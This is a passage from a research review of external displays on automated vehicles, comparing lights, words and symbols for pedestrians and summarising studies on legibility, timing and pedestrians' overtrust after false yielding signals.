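People stepped out significantly earlier with the pulsing band, with or without the lamp, than with no display. They were also quicker on average with the moving section, but that difference was not significant. The three displays did not differ significantly from one another. People who liked the moving section said it showed that the car had detected them, while others found it ambiguous or hard to notice.

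The researchers measured no benefit from adding the lamp. Fewer than half of the participants noticed it, and three thought it was a camera. People also had to learn what the lamp meant, so it gave them a second signal to interpret and did not clarify the first. The combined version got the lowest scores for usefulness, satisfaction and perceived safety, but the differences were not significant.

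The faster crossings don't show that people had understood the slow pulse. The car approached at 20 km/h, began to brake seven metres from the participant and stopped four metres away. Braking to a halt over three metres takes about 1.1 seconds, so on average people stepped out after the car had stopped. The researchers don't give the pulse rate, but if each pulse lasted 2.5 seconds, as in the Leeds simulator studies of the same project's light band, people set off a little over halfway through the first one. They may simply have taken a light coming on as a sign that the car would wait.

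The participants had learned that this car always stopped. Of the 29, 21 said they had felt well informed about what it would do next. More people gave the braking as a reason (16) than the displays (11). Some described the cyan light as green, which supports the concern that people may confuse the two colours on the street.

Other tests of the same displays gave mixed results. *Go Ahead, Please!* summarises a simulator study at BMW in which the three displays made no difference to untrained people. The pulsing band led to earlier crossings only after the researchers explained how the displays worked. On a test track in Turin, the displays didn't seem to affect when people crossed, though the moving section made them more confident and comfortable with the car.

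### A robot sign and a countdown in Michigan

In *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments*, Alhawiti, Kwigizile and colleagues (2024) took a flashing green light and added, in turn, a picture of a robot to show that the vehicle was driving itself and a countdown of the time left to cross.

On a street at Western Michigan University, 31 people watched a small driverless shuttle approach at about 4 mph and raised a hand when they would have crossed. The researchers repeatedly reminded them that the shuttle might not stop. Participants did this first alone and then with two other pedestrians nearby. The researchers also showed a picture of the displays to 171 passers-by. The table gives the results from the trials with other pedestrians present.

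| Measure | No display | Green light | Light and robot | Light, robot and countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to cross, street test | 6% | 19% | 32% | 65% |
| Willing to cross, survey | 3% | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Ease of understanding (1 to 7), street test | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7), street test | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Time to decide, street test | 15.6 s | 11.6 s | 10.4 s | 9.1 s |

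Each addition improved every measure. The rise in willingness to cross was larger than any gain from the words and figures in the British experiment, though the two experiments used different measures. The shuttle moved at little more than walking pace, so people had far longer to study the display than they would on an ordinary street.

The effect of the robot sign is harder to explain. Of the 31 participants, 26 correctly understood it to mean that the vehicle was driving itself. That doesn't tell a pedestrian whether the vehicle will stop, yet the share willing to cross rose from 19% to 32%. People may have been reassured to know why nobody was driving, or they may have assumed that a vehicle marked as automated would also yield. That assumption would be a problem for marker lamps too.

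Most participants understood the countdown as the time they had left to cross, which also implies that the vehicle will wait. The words SLOWING and STOPPED don't convey this, and neither does a pulsing light. Alhawiti and colleagues avoided words such as "walk" because they consider advice to pedestrians risky. But a green light with a countdown comes close to giving the same advice, and it is safe only if the vehicle waits until the time runs out.

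Three weeks later, 14 of the participants came back and met the shuttle again with other pedestrians nearby. Compared with the first session, the number willing to cross rose from 10 to all 14 with the light, robot and countdown, from 4 to 8 with the light and robot, and from 3 to 4 with the plain green light.

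## Which symbols people recognise, and what limits text

The British, Munich and Michigan experiments each added something to a light, but a carmaker could instead show only a word or a picture. Several teams have compared such displays. They agree fairly well about which ones confuse people, but not about whether a word works better than a symbol.

### Complete displays side by side

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Laboratory-based Tests Suggest the Use of External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022) summarises a test that the research company Westat and the University of Michigan ran for the federal road-safety agency. Thirty people watched videos of a black Cadillac with one of six displays:

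- a beacon for the automated driving system
- a light bar
- a pair of eyes meaning "I see you"
- the word "Yielding"
- walk and don't-walk symbols
- flashing headlamps

Each of the 29 trials paired a display with something the car did, such as yielding before the crosswalk or driving through it.

Participants liked the walk and don't-walk symbols best, which the researchers attribute to people recognising them everywhere. Explaining the displays improved comprehension of all six, but participants still disliked the ones they found unfamiliar and unintuitive.

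Participants also understood a yielding car better when the display switched to its final message as the car began to brake rather than after it had stopped. A word like "Yielding" can easily be shown that early, but a walk symbol would encourage people to cross in front of a moving car.

The researchers don't claim that their results apply beyond the one simple crosswalk they tested. Participants were overconfident, probably because they could answer only yes or no, so the researchers recommend adding a "don't know" option.

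Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022) at the Beijing Institute of Technology interviewed 90 people, the youngest aged nine, for *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective*, and used 85 of the responses. They compared six display designs, each with a green version for "you have right of way" and a red one for "you should yield". The text was in Chinese characters. Participants watched an animated car slow down from 30 km/h and stop at a zebra crossing, judged what the car intended, and rated the display from 1 to 5.

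| Design | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.09 |
| Text and symbol | 3.86 |
| Symbol | 3.05 |
| Traffic lights | 2.99 |
| Arrow | 2.65 |
| Tick and cross | 2.51 |

Text, with or without a symbol, scored significantly higher than each of the other four designs, which did not differ significantly from one another. Guo and colleagues think people needed more time to work out whether the arrow, the tick and cross, and the traffic lights referred to the pedestrian or the car. A green arrow, for example, could show where the pedestrian may walk or where the car is about to go.

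The ratings combine how clear a display seemed, how confident it made people feel and how satisfied they were with it, so they measure how much people liked the display more than how well they understood it. Guo and colleagues conclude that text helps some groups understand faster, but they report neither response times nor how many people read each display correctly.

*Safety Implications of Automated Vehicles Providing External Communication to Pedestrians* (Wang, Motamedi and Canas Bajo, 2019) compared text with symbols on a real car in two Wizard-of-Oz field studies in California. The studies took place at three intersections that had crosswalks but no traffic lights. An LED panel on the car showed one of three kinds of information: what the car intended to do (such as the word "stopping"), what the pedestrian should do (such as an icon meaning it was safe to cross), or whether the car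 had detected the pedestrian (an open or closed eye).

The word stating the car's intention and the icon giving advice both worked better than the eye. People rated the easily understood displays well, whether they used text or symbols, and said these displays helped them feel safe and trust the car. But no display changed how long people took to decide, and the car's slowing remained an important cue.

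An eye is one of the easiest pictures to recognise, so poor recognition can't have been the problem. Pedestrians who know that a car has detected them still don't know whether it will stop, which may also be why perception messages did poorly in the study by Faas and colleagues.

The studies rank text and symbols differently partly because they used different messages. The federal test compared symbols that address the pedestrian with the word "Yielding", which describes the car. This was a weak choice of text, because the word had left people in the large survey of text messages unsure whether they could go.

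*Evaluating Visual eHMI Formats for Pedestrian Crossing Confirmation in Electric Autonomous Vehicles* (Noomwongs, Kitpramongsri and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison, because all its displays addressed the pedestrian. At Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, 100 people watched videos of a small bus approaching a crosswalk and pressed a key when they understood what it was going to do. The table shows the average time from the start of the video to the key press.

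| Display | Green | White |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian symbol and WALK | 3.61 s | 3.89 s |
| Arrow and WALK | 3.71 s | 3.86 s |
| Pedestrian symbol | 3.73 s | 3.92 s |
| Arrow and CROSS | 3.73 s | 3.93 s |
| WALK | 3.76 s | 3.94 s |
| Pedestrian symbol and CROSS | 3.84 s | 4.04 s |
| Arrow | 3.91 s | 4.03 s |
| CROSS | 4.01 s | 4.16 s |

Times for the green pedestrian symbol and the green word WALK differed by only 0.03 seconds, and combining them was slightly faster than using either alone. Individual times varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, and not all of the differences between displays were statistically significant. In a later test with eight people and a real automated shuttle, the same displays were fastest and slowest.

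Participants could also tell from the bus's movement that it was yielding. It drove 16 metres at 30 km/h and then braked to a stop over another 16 metres, so braking began about 1.9 seconds into the video. By 3.6 seconds, the bus had slowed to about 17 km/h. Because every display meant that the bus was yielding, participants could also learn to press the key as soon as they saw one, whatever it showed.

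### Why some symbols are easy to read

People recognise a symbol mainly because they have already learned it elsewhere. Wesseling (2025) tested this against the idea that some signals need no learning in *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology. A virtual-reality experiment with participants from two cultures compared displays based on traffic signs and road markings with displays that relied on innate tendencies, which might work anywhere.

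Participants from both cultures found the learned designs more intuitive and accepted them more readily, but didn't decide any faster with them. Pedestrians preferred symbols from traffic signs, while drivers preferred road markings, perhaps because the two groups are used to looking for information in different places.

Signs differ between countries, so a symbol learned from a sign is familiar only where that sign is used. In another of Wesseling's virtual-reality experiments, symbols worked best in Germany, while in China both symbols and human-like displays were suitable. She recommends symbols as a common foundation, with software that adapts the content to each region. She also advises against adding a carmaker's branding, because it affected how well people recognised the symbols.

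The icon experiment by Weiß and colleagues suggests a second condition, that the symbol should be about the pedestrian. Participants rated how clear each icon was from 1 to 10. The pedestrian-centred icons averaged 9.3 when the car was yielding and 8.6 when it was not. The vehicle-centred icons averaged 5.2 and 4.0, about the same as deliberately ambiguous icons. Memorising a pattern of dots at the same time did not significantly affect how well people understood any of the icons.

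The best-known pictures of pedestrians in traffic come from pedestrian lights, where they are instructions. This is a problem for designers who want a display to describe the car. People will recognise a walking figure, but they will also take it as permission to cross. A new picture of a car about to stop avoids this, but people have to learn what it means.

### When one picture has two meanings

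A walking figure on a car could mean "you may walk" or "pedestrian detected". Suppose one manufacturer shows the figure when its car yields, and another shows it when its car detects someone. A person who learned the symbol from the first manufacturer's cars may step out in front of one of the second's, which has detected them but may not stop. The walking figure in the British experiment caused a similar confusion about whether it was advice to the pedestrian or a description of the car.

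A raised hand is even less clear. On American pedestrian lights, it means "don't start crossing". In the French study *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, a hand on an amber square meant that the car was yielding but the pedestrian should wait for it to stop. Someone used to the American sign might think the car was going to drive on, while someone else might see a driver's gesture meaning "I'm stopping for you" and start crossing at once. Participants rated how easy the whole display was to understand, so their ratings don't show what they took the hand to mean.

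Based on the clarity scores from Weiß and colleagues, about 3% of answers went against the majority for the pedestrian-centred icons, 25% for the vehicle-centred icon on a yielding car, about 30% for the vehicle-centred warning icon, and around 40% for the ambiguous icons, which is close to an even split.

Some of this disagreement must come from guessing. Participants had to answer yes or no, like those in the federal test, and the low clarity ratings suggest that many knew they were unsure. An unsure pedestrian on a street can wait, so probably fewer than 30% would step out in front of a moving car because of the icon. The 30% figure still shows that the icon failed as a warning.

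### How the street changes what an icon means

Tests that show a car on its own leave out most of what pedestrians use to interpret a sign. For *Effects of traffic context on eHMI icon comprehension* (2022), Eisele and Petzoldt showed 175 people in Germany pictures of three icons, meaning "you can cross", "do not cross" and "pedestrian detected". One group saw the icons without context, while the other saw them with varying amounts of relevant context, such as traffic regulations or the behaviour of other road users.

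People given context interpreted the icons more accurately and felt more certain. Context helped most when people first saw an icon and less once they had learned it. Eisele and Petzoldt conclude that experiments without context may underestimate how well people would understand icons on a real street.

This is a fair objection to many of the surveys, including the one by Weiß and colleagues, which showed a car in a parking lot. But how much the surroundings help depends on the place. At a zebra crossing, the road markings already suggest that the car should stop, so a walking figure is easy to interpret. On a road with no crossing, pedestrians have fewer cues and are most likely to need a display.

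Context can also mislead people. If a pedestrian on the far kerb steps out because another car has stopped, someone else may take that as confirmation that the figure on the nearer car means "walk". Eisele and Petzoldt tested relevant context, so their result doesn't cover such cases. Eisele warns in his later doctoral thesis, *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (2025), that people can misinterpret a display when it doesn't match what they expect.

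### Who can read the words

Text avoids many of these ambiguities, but only for people who can read the language. Noomwongs and colleagues found that WALK works about as well as a symbol in Bangkok, but they accepted only participants who knew enough English to understand WALK and CROSS. Their finding therefore doesn't apply to people there who read only Thai. In Bazilinskyy and colleagues' survey of 227 text messages, Spanish messages influenced Spanish speakers more strongly than English ones did.

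A car could show the local language, but that doesn't help tourists or recent immigrants. Showing two languages doubles the text, and everyone has to find the half they can read. Ford gave the language problem as a reason for choosing lights over text.

Young children and adults who can't read have the same difficulty in their own language. A six-year-old may know the green walking figure from pedestrian lights before being able to read "Pedestrian first". The Beijing survey included 13 people aged 9 to 15 and nobody younger.

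The effect of old age is less clear. In the Beijing survey, people over 60 rated text more highly than those aged 16 to 45 did, and text with a symbol more highly than those aged 26 to 45 did. People without a driving licence also liked text, with or without a symbol, more than licence holders did. Text may appeal to people who know fewer traffic signs, but the researchers did not separate the effects of age, holding a licence and knowing the rules.

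People who like text don't necessarily read it quickly. In Bangkok, people over 60 took the longest to understand the displays, and which display they saw made less difference to them. Noomwongs and colleagues suggest larger symbols and stronger contrast for older pedestrians. However, they recruited most of this group through nursing homes and the youngest through universities, so age may not be the only reason for the gap.

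In the French experiment with the amber hand, 20 older participants, with an average age of 67.5, and 20 younger ones rated how safe the car's braking was. Without the display, the older group rated it as safer when they watched from the pavement than when they sat in the car, while the younger group gave similar ratings from both positions. With the display, the older group's ratings became much like the younger group's. But everyone saw the car without the display first, so practice may explain part of the change. The display also combined symbols, text and a projected crosswalk, so it is unclear which of them helped.

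### How large the letters have to be

Participants in these surveys read the displays on a nearby screen, but a pedestrian may need to read the same word from much further away. In the second Leeds experiment, the car began braking 40 metres from the pedestrian, so a word meant to help from the start of braking has to be legible at that distance.

The US government's manual for road signs, the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, recommends at least one inch of letter height for every 30 feet of reading distance, or about one centimetre for every 3.6 metres.

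letter height = reading distance ÷ 3.6 m per cm = 40 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 11 cm

A standard European number plate is 11 cm high, so each letter would have to be as tall as the whole plate. A word's width depends on the typeface. If each character, including the gap after it, is 0.8 times as wide as the letters are tall, words need the following widths.

| Reading distance | Letter height | Width of WALK | Width of SLOWING | Width of SAFE TO CROSS |
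|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 3 cm | 9 cm | 16 cm | 29 cm |
| 20 m | 6 cm | 18 cm | 31 cm | 58 cm |
| 40 m | 11 cm | 36 cm | 62 cm | 116 cm |
| 60 m | 17 cm | 53 cm | 93 cm | 173 cm |

A typical car is about 1.8 metres wide, with roughly a metre between the headlamps. In letters large enough to read from 40 metres, WALK or SLOWING would fit in that space if the grille, number plate and sensors left enough room. SAFE TO CROSS would need two lines, on a panel about 62 cm wide and at least 25 cm high.

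The smaller the letters, the later people can read the word. Letters 5 cm high become legible at about 18 metres. In the Leeds experiment, the car was that close two seconds after it began to brake, when it had slowed from 48 to 31 km/h. The pedestrian would have been unable to read the word for more than a third of the 5.5 seconds the car took to stop.

The manual's ratio is also a minimum, and it assumes fairly good eyesight. British drivers have to be able to read a number plate, with characters 7.9 cm high, from 20 metres. Someone who only just passes that test would need letters about 16 cm high to read a word at 40 metres, which would make SLOWING almost 90 cm wide. Pedestrians don't have to pass an eyesight test. Rain, glare and a dirty display would shorten the reading distance further. The ratio doesn't carry over directly to Chinese, which needs fewer characters for a message but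 packs more strokes into each one.

Symbols also need space. For pedestrian lights, the same US manual recommends figures at least nine inches (23 cm) high where people start crossing more than 100 feet (30 metres) from the signal. A square panel of that size has about three-quarters of the area of the word SLOWING in 11 cm letters, but it is much narrower, so it is easier to fit on a grille, and its width doesn't change with the language.

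A designer can also save space by showing words only at close range. The French display added "Veuillez Traverser" ("please cross") only once the car had stopped, two or five metres from the pedestrian. To be legible at 40 metres, that phrase would have to be about 1.6 metres wide. At five metres, letters 1.4 cm high are enough under the US ratio, but by then the pedestrian can see that the car has stopped.

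## When pedestrians trust a display too much or lose trust in it

A word or symbol that pedestrians can read from 40 metres lets them decide to cross while the car is still moving fast. This saves them a few seconds if the car then stops, but if it drives on, anyone who relied on the display alone will be in the road.

### What researchers count as trust

Most studies measure trust by asking participants about it, but the questions differ. Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022), in *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, asked "How much would you trust the vehicle to stop for you?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019), in *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, asked separately about trust in the display and confidence in the car, which averaged 4.29 and 3.79 out of 5.

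Some researchers also record what people do, such as whether they step out before the car has slowed or are on the road when it passes. They may then make the display fail and track how ratings and crossings change over the next few trials.

According to Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, people's trust in a display should match what it can do. People can trust it too much (overtrust), or trust it too little and lose the display's benefit.

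More trust is not always better, as a simple formula shows. Suppose a share e of a car's yielding signals is false, and a share r of pedestrians step out on the signal without checking the car. Let b be the benefit of the time saved when the signal is right, and h the harm done when it is wrong.

average gain per signal = r × [(1 − e) × b − e × h]

More trust raises r, which multiplies the term in brackets, so it helps if the signal is reliable enough to make that term positive and does more harm otherwise. If being hit is 10,000 times as bad as a saved wait is good, more trust helps only if the signal is wrong less than about once in 10,000 times. The 10,000 figure is only an illustration, and real pedestrians can also check the car halfway across.

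### Steady and pulsing lights on cars and buses

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), where Lau and her colleagues work, has run several studies of the same light band on vehicles of different sizes. In the 2022 study, 149 people watched short online videos of a small car and a bus approaching at 30 km/h in a shared space, a street with no signs showing who goes first.

The light band under the windscreen was off, steady or pulsing. A steady light meant that the vehicle was driving itself. In the pulsing condition, the light stayed steady until the vehicle was 25 metres away, then pulsed to show that the vehicle intended to yield. Participants learned both meanings from tutorial videos. The vehicle either braked almost to a standstill or kept its speed, and every video stopped with the vehicle 11 metres away.

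The table gives the average ratings from 1 to 7, combining the car and the bus and the videos with and without braking.

| Measure | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the vehicle will stop | 2.74 | 2.97 | 4.38 |
| Perceived safety | 3.02 | 3.50 | 4.62 |
| Willingness to cross | 2.82 | 3.12 | 4.63 |

The pulsing light raised trust by 1.6 points compared with no light, almost as much as braking did (1.8 points). The two effects may be this close partly because braking is harder to see on a home computer than on a street, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge.

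The steady light raised trust by only 0.2 points, but the increase was statistically significant. The light meant only that the vehicle was driving itself, yet it made people slightly more confident that the vehicle would stop. A marker lamp could have the same effect.

People found the bus more threatening and dangerous than the car, but did not trust it significantly less. They were only slightly less willing to cross in front of it (3.45 compared with 3.59). An earlier online study with 155 people, *One Solution Fits all?* by Lau, Jipp and Oehl, also found that a changing light made people feel safer than a steady light or no light, on both a car and a bus.

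DLR has since repeated the comparison in virtual reality, where participants pressed a button on a controller when they would cross. *Safe interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2025) reports that people felt safer and started crossing sooner with the pulsing light, whatever the size of the vehicle. The steady light made them more confident in front of a bus but less confident in front of a car. The summary gives no figures for the size of these effects.

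Other researchers have also found that displays raise trust. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* compared a display with human-like features to one based on ordinary road signals. People felt more secure with either display than with a car that had none, and they trusted the car more with the human-like one. A human-like design doesn't make the signal more accurate, though it may make the car more appealing.

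### When the light and the movement disagree

In some of the DLR online videos, the light pulsed but the vehicle kept its speed. The table shows how willing people were to cross, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yields | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Car drives on | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus yields | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus drives on | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

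Compared with no light, the pulse raised willingness to cross about as much when it falsely signaled yielding as when the signal was true. For the car, the increase was 1.8 points when it was yielding and 1.7 points when it was not. For the bus, it was 1.9 points in both cases.

Even with the pulsing light on, people were about two points less willing to cross when the vehicle drove on than when it stopped. But they seem to have added the two cues together rather than used one to check the other, so they were almost as willing to cross in front of a car that was driving on with a false pulse (3.55) as in front of an unlit car that was stopping (3.96). At 30 km/h, a car 11 metres away arrives in 1.3 seconds.

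Perceived safety followed a similar pattern. When the car drove on, ratings rose from 2.37 with no light to 3.58 with the false pulse. For the bus, they rose from 2.37 to 3.73. (The paper's text once describes the car's ratings as lower with the pulse, but its figures show the opposite.)

People who found the light more helpful were also more willing to cross on the false pulse. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.81 for the car and 0.73 for the bus, where 1 is a perfect match. Willingness to cross was much more weakly correlated with how helpful people found the vehicle's movement, at 0.24 for the car and 0.30 for the bus.

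In the virtual-reality study, by contrast, people felt unsafe when the vehicle signalled that it would stop and then drove on. One possible reason for the difference is that the online videos ended while the vehicle was still 11 metres away, so viewers never saw that the signal was wrong. The online ratings measure how people feel while they may still believe the signal, which is when they would decide to step out.

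### Stepping out on a false signal

Ratings can't show whether people would actually walk in front of the car. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested this in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), with 60 people aged 18 to 35 in the walk-in simulator at Leeds. The car had a thick white light band around its top edges and grille that pulsed every 0.8 seconds. The researchers had made the band brighter after some people in pilot tests overlooked it.

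The participants had good reason to rely on the light. They had read in the consent form that the car was yielding if the light was on and might or might not yield if the light was off. In the first 36 trials, the car yielded all 18 times the light came on, but only six of the 18 times it stayed off.

In trial 37, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car continued at 48 km/h. It would reach the participant 2.8 seconds later, slightly less than the three seconds it takes to walk across the lane.

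Of the 53 participants analysed, 19 (36%) were on the road when the front of the car passed. Almost everyone had walked to the kerb and stopped there, and some then started to cross as soon as the light came on. A few noticed that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back. The car hit those who had gone more than about a metre into the road, but the paper doesn't give the number. Across the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past with its light off, only four people were on the road as it passed.

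The researchers excluded seven people who had often walked in front of cars that were not yielding, because the researchers considered this behavior unrealistic. Including these people in the analysis gave much the same results.

The 36% figure applies to people who know what a signal means and have never seen it fail. On a street, many pedestrians won't have learned the signal and may not notice it, so fewer would probably step out because of it. People may also be bolder in a simulation because the car can't hurt them. But a light that works correctly can mislead people in the same way if the car is slowing for another pedestrian or for traffic ahead.

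In the smaller experiment by Holländer and colleagues, nobody stepped out on a false signal. Their 18 participants, aged 18 to 80, encountered a virtual-reality car that showed symbols like those on American pedestrian lights. A green person meant the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would drive on. The researchers explained both symbols beforehand. Half saw 12 correct displays, and the other half saw one wrong display, in the ninth trial.

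In all 207 trials with a correct display, participants did what it indicated. In nine trials the display was wrong. The error alternated between participants, so the car either showed the green person and drove on, or showed the yellow hand and stopped. Participants waited in all nine trials and there were no collisions, but waiting went against the display only when it showed the green person.

Only four or five people therefore encountered the dangerous error. If each had been as likely to step out as the participants in Leeds, there was still an 11% to 17% chance that none of them would step out, so the two experiments may not conflict.

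The harmless error shows that people can also rely too much on a warning. Participants who saw the yellow hand kept waiting in front of a fully stopped car and told the experimenter they did so because of the hand. In both kinds of error, people acted on the more cautious cue.

Of the nine people who saw an error, seven hesitated during that trial. Yet only two of them said afterwards that the car had not behaved as expected, and nobody told the experimenter that the display had been wrong. Holländer and colleagues suggest that people would rather assume a system works than keep checking it. The participants may also have been judging the car over all 12 trials, 11 of which went as expected.

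### How quickly trust returns after an error

In Leeds, trust averaged between 1.6 and 2.4 out of 10 in the trials where the light was wrong, while perceived risk rose to between 7.8 and 8.9. Both ratings began to recover in the next trial, but participants remained more careful. In the 12 trials after the first failure, they stepped onto the road later when the light was on than they had before the failure. When the light failed a second time, only five of the 53 participants were on the road as the car passed.

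Trust in the German experiment also fell sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. Holländer and colleagues compared the two groups' average ratings over all 12 trials and concluded that a single error severely affects perceived safety and confidence. But in their table, the group that saw the error gave the higher ratings, with perceived safety averaging 4.31 out of 5, compared with 3.88 in the other group. With only nine people in each group, the two probably differed from the start, so the drop in the ninth trial is better evidence of the error's effect than the averages.

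Repeated errors seem to do more damage. Hensch and colleagues showed 19 people aged 23 to 38 and 17 aged 65 to 77 videos of a car approaching at 15 km/h in a car park, and asked them to imagine crossing an empty parking space. A light in the windscreen showed the steady and sweeping signals from the Chemnitz van, again meaning that the car was driving itself or would let them cross. Participants rated the light after the researchers explained it, a second time after 18 correct trials, and a third time after 18 more trials, six of which contained an error.

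| Measure | After the explanation | After 18 correct trials | After 18 trials with six errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 5.32 | 4.04 |
| Usefulness (−2 to 2) | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | – | 5.69 | 4.22 |
| Vigilance towards the light (0 to 100) | – | 87.9 | 91.1 |

After the errors, trust fell below its starting level. People also said they paid slightly more attention to the light. They gave only one rating for the whole block, so the study shows how they judged a display that was wrong a third of the time, but not how fast trust would have returned once the errors stopped.

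In three of the six errors, the light swept but the car drove harmlessly past the parking space. In the other three, the light stayed steady while the car turned into the space the pedestrian wanted to cross. The missing signal was dangerous, although it was not a false invitation to cross. Hensch and colleagues suspect that this second type of error caused most of the fall in trust.

Older participants trusted the light more than younger ones did, averaging 5.17 compared with 4.29 over the whole session. They also lowered their usefulness ratings less after the errors. Hensch and colleagues see this as a tendency to rely on the light too much. They suggest older people may have found it harder to remember how often the light had failed, because the rating came only at the end of each block.

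The evidence for this is limited. Trust itself fell by about the same amount in both groups. The study also reports ratings rather than crossing decisions, so it can't show that older people would have acted on a wrong signal more often. The result is still a concern because older pedestrians take longer to react and to get out of the way.

### Why timing is part of a signal's meaning

A light that comes on before the car begins to slow is a prediction that the pedestrian can't yet check against the car's movement. If the light comes on during braking, the pedestrian can compare it with what the car is doing. If it comes on after the car has stopped, it confirms what the pedestrian can already see.

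Kaleefathullah and colleagues turned the light on one second before the car began to brake for half of their participants, and one second after for the other half. The car began braking either 33 or 43 metres away. Its distance and speed when the light came on can be calculated from the published braking rates.

| Light comes on | Car's distance | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second before braking | 46 or 56 m | 48 km/h |
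| 1 second after braking begins | 21 or 31 m | 38 or 40 km/h |
| False signal | 38 m | 48 km/h |

People who saw the early light stepped onto the road sooner than those who saw the late one. They also rated their understanding of the car higher. Their trust was slightly higher too, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers expected the early light to mislead more people when it failed, but in the first failure about the same proportion of each group was on the road (10 of 28 people in the early group and nine of 25 in the late group). Apart from one practice trial, the late group had only ever seen the light on a car that had been braking for a second. They could have noticed that this car was still travelling at full speed, but they seem to have reacted to the light coming on without comparing it with the car's speed.

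In the second failure, five people in the late group were on the road, compared with none in the early group. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the early group had learned to wait briefly and check that the car was slowing, which they could do and still cross early. The late group had less time to check and still benefit from the signal. This explanation is speculative, and the researchers say the result needs replicating.

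The early light also changes what children do. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2024) reports a virtual-reality experiment by Jodie Plumert, Elizabeth O'Neal and colleagues at the University of Iowa. Adults and nearly 100 children aged 8 to 12 crossed one lane in front of driverless cars, some of which stopped for them, either gradually or abruptly. For one group, a light on the roof changed from red to green early when the car yielded. For another group it changed late, and a third group saw no light.

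According to the University of Iowa's *Iowa researchers say clear, well-timed signals on cars provide safest outcomes* (2024), children stepped out 1.5 seconds sooner on average when the car's light turned green early than when it turned green after the car had stopped. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers about two metres, or half a lane, in that time.

Children who saw the early light behaved much like those who saw no light, stepping out before the car had stopped. Those who saw the late light waited for it, because they treated it like a walk signal. Adults, by contrast, crossed sooner with the early light than with none.

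Plumert therefore recommends that the signal come on only when the car stops. O'Neal adds that an early signal may keep traffic moving but is probably dangerous for children. The experiment shows that children set off earlier with an early light, but it doesn't show that more of them get hurt. It also had no false signals, so it doesn't show how children would react if the light turned green and the car kept going.

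The recommendation conflicts with the federal test in the United States, where people understood a yielding car better when its final message appeared as it began to brake. Both results can be right, since the U.S. result concerns comprehension and the other concerns when children step out. To follow both, a car could describe what it is doing while it brakes and invite people to cross only once it has stopped, much as the French display with the amber hand did.

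### Whether a clearer display is riskier when it fails

People can act on a false signal only if they notice it and think they understand it. A clear display may therefore be more dangerous than an obscure one when it fails, and text, which people understand best at first sight, could be the most dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that pedestrians can trust a display too much. In the Leeds experiment where cars sometimes slowed for a queue, most of the collisions involved the familiar flashing headlights. Lau and colleagues cite another experiment in which people behaved less carefully in front of a car with a text display. The researchers who ran it attributed this to overtrust.

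But how clear a display is depends on what people have learned as well as on its type. The Leeds participants who stepped out on a false pulse had read what the light meant and rated it easy to understand from the start, so for them an abstract light was as clear as a word. An untrained pedestrian might not have stepped out, but would not have benefited from a correct signal either.

A clear display may also make an error easier to spot. If a car shows a green walking figure but isn't slowing, the contradiction is obvious to anyone who looks at both. People who aren't sure what a pulsing light means can't tell whether the car's movement contradicts it. The obvious contradiction may be one reason nobody stepped out in front of the car with the green figure in Holländer's experiment, although only four or five people faced that situation.

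People also don't always follow a clear sign. Hochman and colleagues found that a quarter of students' decisions went against the sign on the car's roof. Students sometimes refused to cross in front of close cars with green signs and sometimes chose to cross in front of distant cars with red signs. The study used still pictures, but its results suggest that distance can outweigh a clear instruction.

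None of these malfunction studies compared false text with a false light on the same car. Holländer and colleagues tested symbols, while Kaleefathullah, Lau, Hensch and their respective colleagues tested lights. The experiments also differed in the car's speed, the timing of the signal and the number of correct signals that came before the false one. To find out whether a false "STOPPING" message leads more people to step into the road than a false light pulse, researchers would need to keep these three conditions the same and teach only some participants the light's meaning beforehand.

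## Displays against the car's own braking, and several cars at once

External displays can mislead people when they fail, so they need to be useful enough to justify that risk. The main objection to them is that they add little, because pedestrians can already tell from a car's speed, distance and braking whether it will stop. A light that pulses while the car visibly slows down only repeats what they can see.

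### Whether an empty seat leaves a gap

De Winter and Dodou's 2022 review covers the arguments for and against displays. The usual argument for them is that an automated car leaves a gap in social interaction that has to be filled. The review also lists other possible benefits, such as smoother encounters and making the car's intentions visible. The counter-argument is that the gap is small. Drivers in Leeds, Munich and Athens made hand gestures in only about 4% of encounters, so pedestrians may not lose much when the driver's seat is empty.

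Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*. They tracked the eyes of 61 people aged 18 to 27 who watched videos of a car approaching at 50 km/h on a road with no crossing. The car either kept its speed, or began to brake after three seconds and stopped after eight, four metres from the viewer. Participants pressed a key to show when they would cross. There were five versions of the car, and each one after the empty-seat version kept the features of the one before it. The table shows the averages for the car that stopped.

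| Version of the car | Time until people would cross | Clarity rating (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible driver | 8.61 s | 7.5 |
| Empty driver's seat | 8.62 s | 7.2 |
| Text label saying the car is automated | 8.61 s | 7.1 |
| Sensors on the roof | 8.65 s | 7.4 |
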